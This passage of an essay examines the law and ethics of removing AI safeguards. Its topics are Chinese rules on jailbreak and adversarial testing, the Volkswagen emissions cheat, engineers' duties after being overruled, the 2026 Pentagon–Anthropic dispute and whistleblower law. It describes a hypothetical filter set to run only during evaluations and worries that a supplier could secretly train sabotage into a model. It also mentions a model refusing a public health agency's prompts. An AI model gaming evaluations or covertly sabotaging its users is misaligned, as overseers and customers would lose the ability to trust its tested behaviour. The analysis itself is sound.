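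A researcher who removes labels to test how robust they are could argue that she did not do so "maliciously". The article doesn't define the word or expressly exempt research, so her argument would have to rely on her purpose and what she did with the results.

### Whether Chinese law protects security testing

The Supreme People's Court's opinion contains no safe harbour for people who test AI models, and China doesn't appear to have a general one elsewhere. Article 16 of the opinion may even count against them. As reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*, it makes people liable under the relevant law if they damage the operational safety of AI by technical means, such as planting false data or attacking a model with adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make it go wrong.

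A jailbreak prompt arguably fits that description, but the article also requires damage to the AI's operation. A tester who uses her own account to extract one forbidden answer leaves the service working normally for everyone else. Someone who floods a service with automated attacks or corrupts its training data would face much greater legal risk.

Under Article 13, people who provide AI code modules free as open source, and disclose the code's functions and security risks, may escape liability if somebody else uses it to infringe rights. This could help the developer of a testing tool in a civil case. It wouldn't clearly help someone who published a tool for defeating safeguards, and it doesn't cover criminal charges.

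The obscenity offence is a smaller risk for a genuine tester because it requires a profit motive. A researcher who gets a companion app to write an obscene passage, reports the flaw and deletes the text is not selling obscene material. She should still avoid circulating the passage, and if she works for a testing firm, a court might take her fee into account.

Some Chinese developers responded to the AlienChat arrests by banning more words and inviting users to test their filters against pornographic and violent content. A user who accepts will try to generate the same kind of material that led to the prosecution. The invitation is good evidence that she meant to improve the filter, so she should keep a copy and stay within its terms. But as with abuse images in Britain, the invitation doesn't make the output legal.

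## Orders from an employer or customer to remove a safeguard

An employer's instruction can't make an illegal act legal. The clearest precedent comes from Volkswagen, where engineers began designing a diesel engine for the United States around 2006, realised that it couldn't meet the country's emissions standards, and built software to cheat the tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, the company gave James Liang the job of calibrating the software to recognise American test cycles. The emissions controls worked properly during tests and much less on the road, where an independent study later measured emissions more than 30 times higher than in the laboratory.

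Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and $20,000, DW reported. Cox wanted to send a message to others, according to *VW engineer jailed for emissions scandal*.

Oliver Schmidt, who managed Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in the United States, learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* says he then met regulators twice "on the instructions of management" and sought approval to sell more cars without telling them why emissions were so high. He pleaded guilty too, and Cox sentenced him to seven years in prison and a $400,000 penalty.

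Instructions didn't excuse either man because Volkswagen had no authority to permit a crime. Both admitted that they knew about the deception and joined it, as conspiracy requires. Neither went to trial, so no court ruled on a defence of following orders, but it would probably have failed. American criminal law may excuse someone who acts under threat of death or serious injury, but not someone who fears losing a job.

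Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although he had joined the scheme years later and hadn't built anything. Liang had cooperated with investigators, while Schmidt was more senior and admitted obstructing justice. According to Fortune (2017), the prosecutor told the court that Schmidt had several chances to tell regulators the truth and "every time he chose to lie". In an AI company, the manager who assures a regulator that a filter is working may therefore be at greater legal risk than the engineer who switched it off.

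A customer's wishes don't excuse a supplier either. IAV, an outside engineering firm, pleaded guilty to its part in the scheme and was fined $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *IAV GmbH Sentenced to Pay $35 Million Criminal Fine*.

### Where the comparison with Volkswagen fails

The Clean Air Act limited what the cars could emit, and Volkswagen needed official certificates to sell them. No such law requires most AI safeguards. An engineer who makes a chatbot refuse fewer questions on a manager's orders commits no crime if the change breaks no law and no promise to anyone else. In that case, Liang's conviction is a poor guide to what the engineer should do.

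It is also harder to show that an AI safeguard matters. Emissions can exceed a legal limit by a measurable amount, but there is no agreed figure for how often a chatbot should refuse. Competent engineers may disagree about whether a filter protects anyone, so a manager who overrules one of them isn't necessarily being reckless.

The comparison works better when a statute does require the safeguard. California's SB 243, for example, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm. An engineer who removes that protocol on a manager's orders helps the company break the law.

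The comparison with Liang also applies when the company deceives someone. Suppose a developer tells customers and outside evaluators that a filter blocks requests about biological weapons, then has an engineer configure it to run only during evaluations. The engineer's work would be very similar to Liang's. Even if no law required the filter, the company could be committing fraud by using the evaluation results to sell the model.

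### What an engineer owes after being overruled

Many orders are neither clearly illegal nor clearly harmless. If an order overrules an engineer's judgment and endangers life or property, NSPE's rule II.1.a requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

The order of these steps matters, as NSPE's Board of Ethical Review explained in an older opinion. A manufacturer was developing a fully automated mass transport system, and the assembly failed its final tests. The engineer in charge reported this to his superiors, who told him they would ship the equipment anyway to meet the contract, without informing the client. He objected, but they shipped it.

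The board decided that his objection wasn't enough. He first had to exhaust every appeal inside the company. If that failed, he should tell his employer what he intended to do, then inform the client and the responsible authorities. Public safety outweighed his duties of loyalty and confidentiality. NSPE has since replaced the canons the board relied on, but the current rule supports the same conclusion.

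Suppose a company is building a chatbot that advises hospital patients about their medicines. The safeguard against dangerous doses fails its tests, and a manager orders an engineer to remove it and deliver the product on time. She should object in writing, attach the test results and appeal to senior management. If they refuse to act, she should warn them that she will tell the hospital, and then do so.

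The last step is harder for a general chatbot, because the engineer may not be able to identify an appropriate authority. Unlike a transport system, which has a safety regulator and a known client, a chatbot may have millions of users and no regulator with power over the safeguard. The engineer could report the order to the company that made the underlying model if it breaches that company's terms. The rule also doesn't apply to safeguards whose removal endangers nobody, such as a filter for swearing. An engineer may still refuse to remove one, but she can't claim that II.1.a requires her to report the order to an outside authority.

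None of this permits secret resistance. An engineer who pretends to remove a filter but leaves it running deceives her employer, and both codes forbid deception in general terms. The employer may also make decisions about other safeguards believing that the filter is gone. She should refuse openly so that someone else can decide what to do next.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026 a customer, the United States Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), gave an order to remove a safeguard. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

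American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed, for instance, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

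That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all the restrictions and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the use of the Act implied that it was essential to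 it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The formal letter arrived the same day.

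### A promise in a contract and a refusal in a model

The two limits were terms in a contract. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the department used Claude. Claude Gov did have a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down.

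Deleting the two limits from the contract would therefore not have changed the model. The department would have gained a legal right to use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Claude might still have refused some of the work because of its training. Conversely, an engineer could retrain a model to accept such work while the contract still prohibited it. A professional who is ordered to "remove the restrictions" needs to ask whether the customer means those in the contract or those in the model, because lawyers and executives handle contract changes and a changed model needs new safety tests.

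The government's case in court relied partly on the concern that Anthropic might secretly train its policy views into a future model, whatever the contract said. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, had found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

The government's fear of sabotage has some basis, because a supplier controls how it trains a model and a customer's tests can miss things. But every AI supplier has that power, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, which a saboteur would not be expected to do.

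### Who should decide what a lawful customer may do

The government's main argument is that a private company shouldn't be able to prohibit a lawful use through its terms of service, because the company isn't democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither the voters nor the troops chose Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

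A practical argument supports the democratic one. Commanders need to know before an operation that a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. According to Fox News (2026), the department also said it didn't want to conduct mass surveillance or build fully autonomous weapons, so it saw the dispute as one about authority.

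Anthropic agreed that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and claimed only the right to decide what it would sell. It objected to autonomous weapons because it didn't think Claude was reliable enough yet, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it said that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, made a similar argument in a brief supporting the company. If the law is out of date, a promise to use Claude lawfully gives people little protection. Amodei also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier.

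If the department had no such plans, the limits would have restricted it little, and if existing law was adequate, Anthropic would have given up little by relying on it. Their real disagreement was over who would decide a doubtful case, such as a weapon whose human supervisor has two seconds to intervene.

Anthropic's position on weapons is easier to defend as professional ethics than its position on surveillance. Engineers are supposed to say when a product isn't fit for a purpose, and the people who trained a model know a good deal about how it fails. The surveillance position depends more on a political judgment about whether the law is adequate, on which an AI company has no special authority. A supplier can still decline work without such authority, provided it does so openly and doesn't abandon a customer mid-operation.

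The democratic argument supports the government's right to choose its suppliers much more strongly than it supports punishing those who decline. The refusal didn't leave the department without AI, since OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

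| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does a "supply chain risk" require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Due process violated? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

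The statute Judge Lin applied defines supply risk as the risk of sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage anything, and concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. The memo justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin stressed that the Defense Department could choose any supplier it liked. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that her ruling permanently blocked the designation under that statute.

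The appeals court judged the other designation by a more lenient standard. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court cited Claude's refusals at one agency, and evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. Lin had described what seems to be the same episode less dramatically. In her account, an unnamed executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and Amodei then assured the department that Anthropic had no objection.

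Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

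Henderson's reading is better for safety, because a supplier has less reason to announce its limits if it faces the same penalty as one that hides them. The majority could answer that a disclosed restriction may still stop a system from working when soldiers need it, and that Congress left it to the Defense Secretary to judge that risk. But a department that knows about a restriction in advance can buy something else.

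The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the court had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. The government's June 2026 order over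 Fable 5 was a separate matter under export-control law.

### Protection for an employee who refuses or reports

Anthropic was able to refuse and then sue, but an engineer who refuses the same kind of order from her employer may lose her job, since most American employees can be dismissed for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold only the largest AI projects reach. The developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". She can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous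 internal channel for reports. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

The act has large gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary product engineer ordered to remove a filter may not qualify. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so if Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms and told staff to prepare Claude for autonomous weapons, an employee could not have relied on the catastrophic-risk ground to object to a lawful military use.

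SB 53 also protects reporting more clearly than refusing. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers some refusals, because it protects employees of any company who refuse to take part in breaking a law, as well as those who report a suspected violation to the government or a manager. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an order to drop a safeguard that the framework promises may be illegal, and section 1102.5 could then protect an employee who refuses. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the employee's argument is then much weaker.

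| Order | Likely protection in California |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher at a frontier developer must drop a promised safeguard against biological weapons | SB 53 if she reports it; the Labor Code if the order is illegal |
| A product engineer at the same company gets the same order | The Labor Code if the order is illegal; probably not SB 53 |
| An engineer at a small companion-app company must remove its suicide protocol | The Labor Code, because SB 243 requires the protocol |
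| Any of them must loosen a filter that no law requires | Usually none for refusing |

The last row is probably the most common situation, and in it a professional code may require an engineer to take action that the law won't protect. NSPE's rule can require her to report a danger even when no statute has been broken, but NSPE can't get her job back if she is fired for it.

US federal law protects employees of defence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a breach of law connected with the contract. The report must go to a recipient such as Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers throughout the United States, but it does not appear to have become law.

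SB 53 lists officials and colleagues as recipients of protected disclosures, but not journalists. An employee who goes to the press first may lose the law's protection even if she is right about the danger. Before she copies internal documents or tells anyone outside the company, she should make a dated record of the order and her objection, and speak to her own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company.
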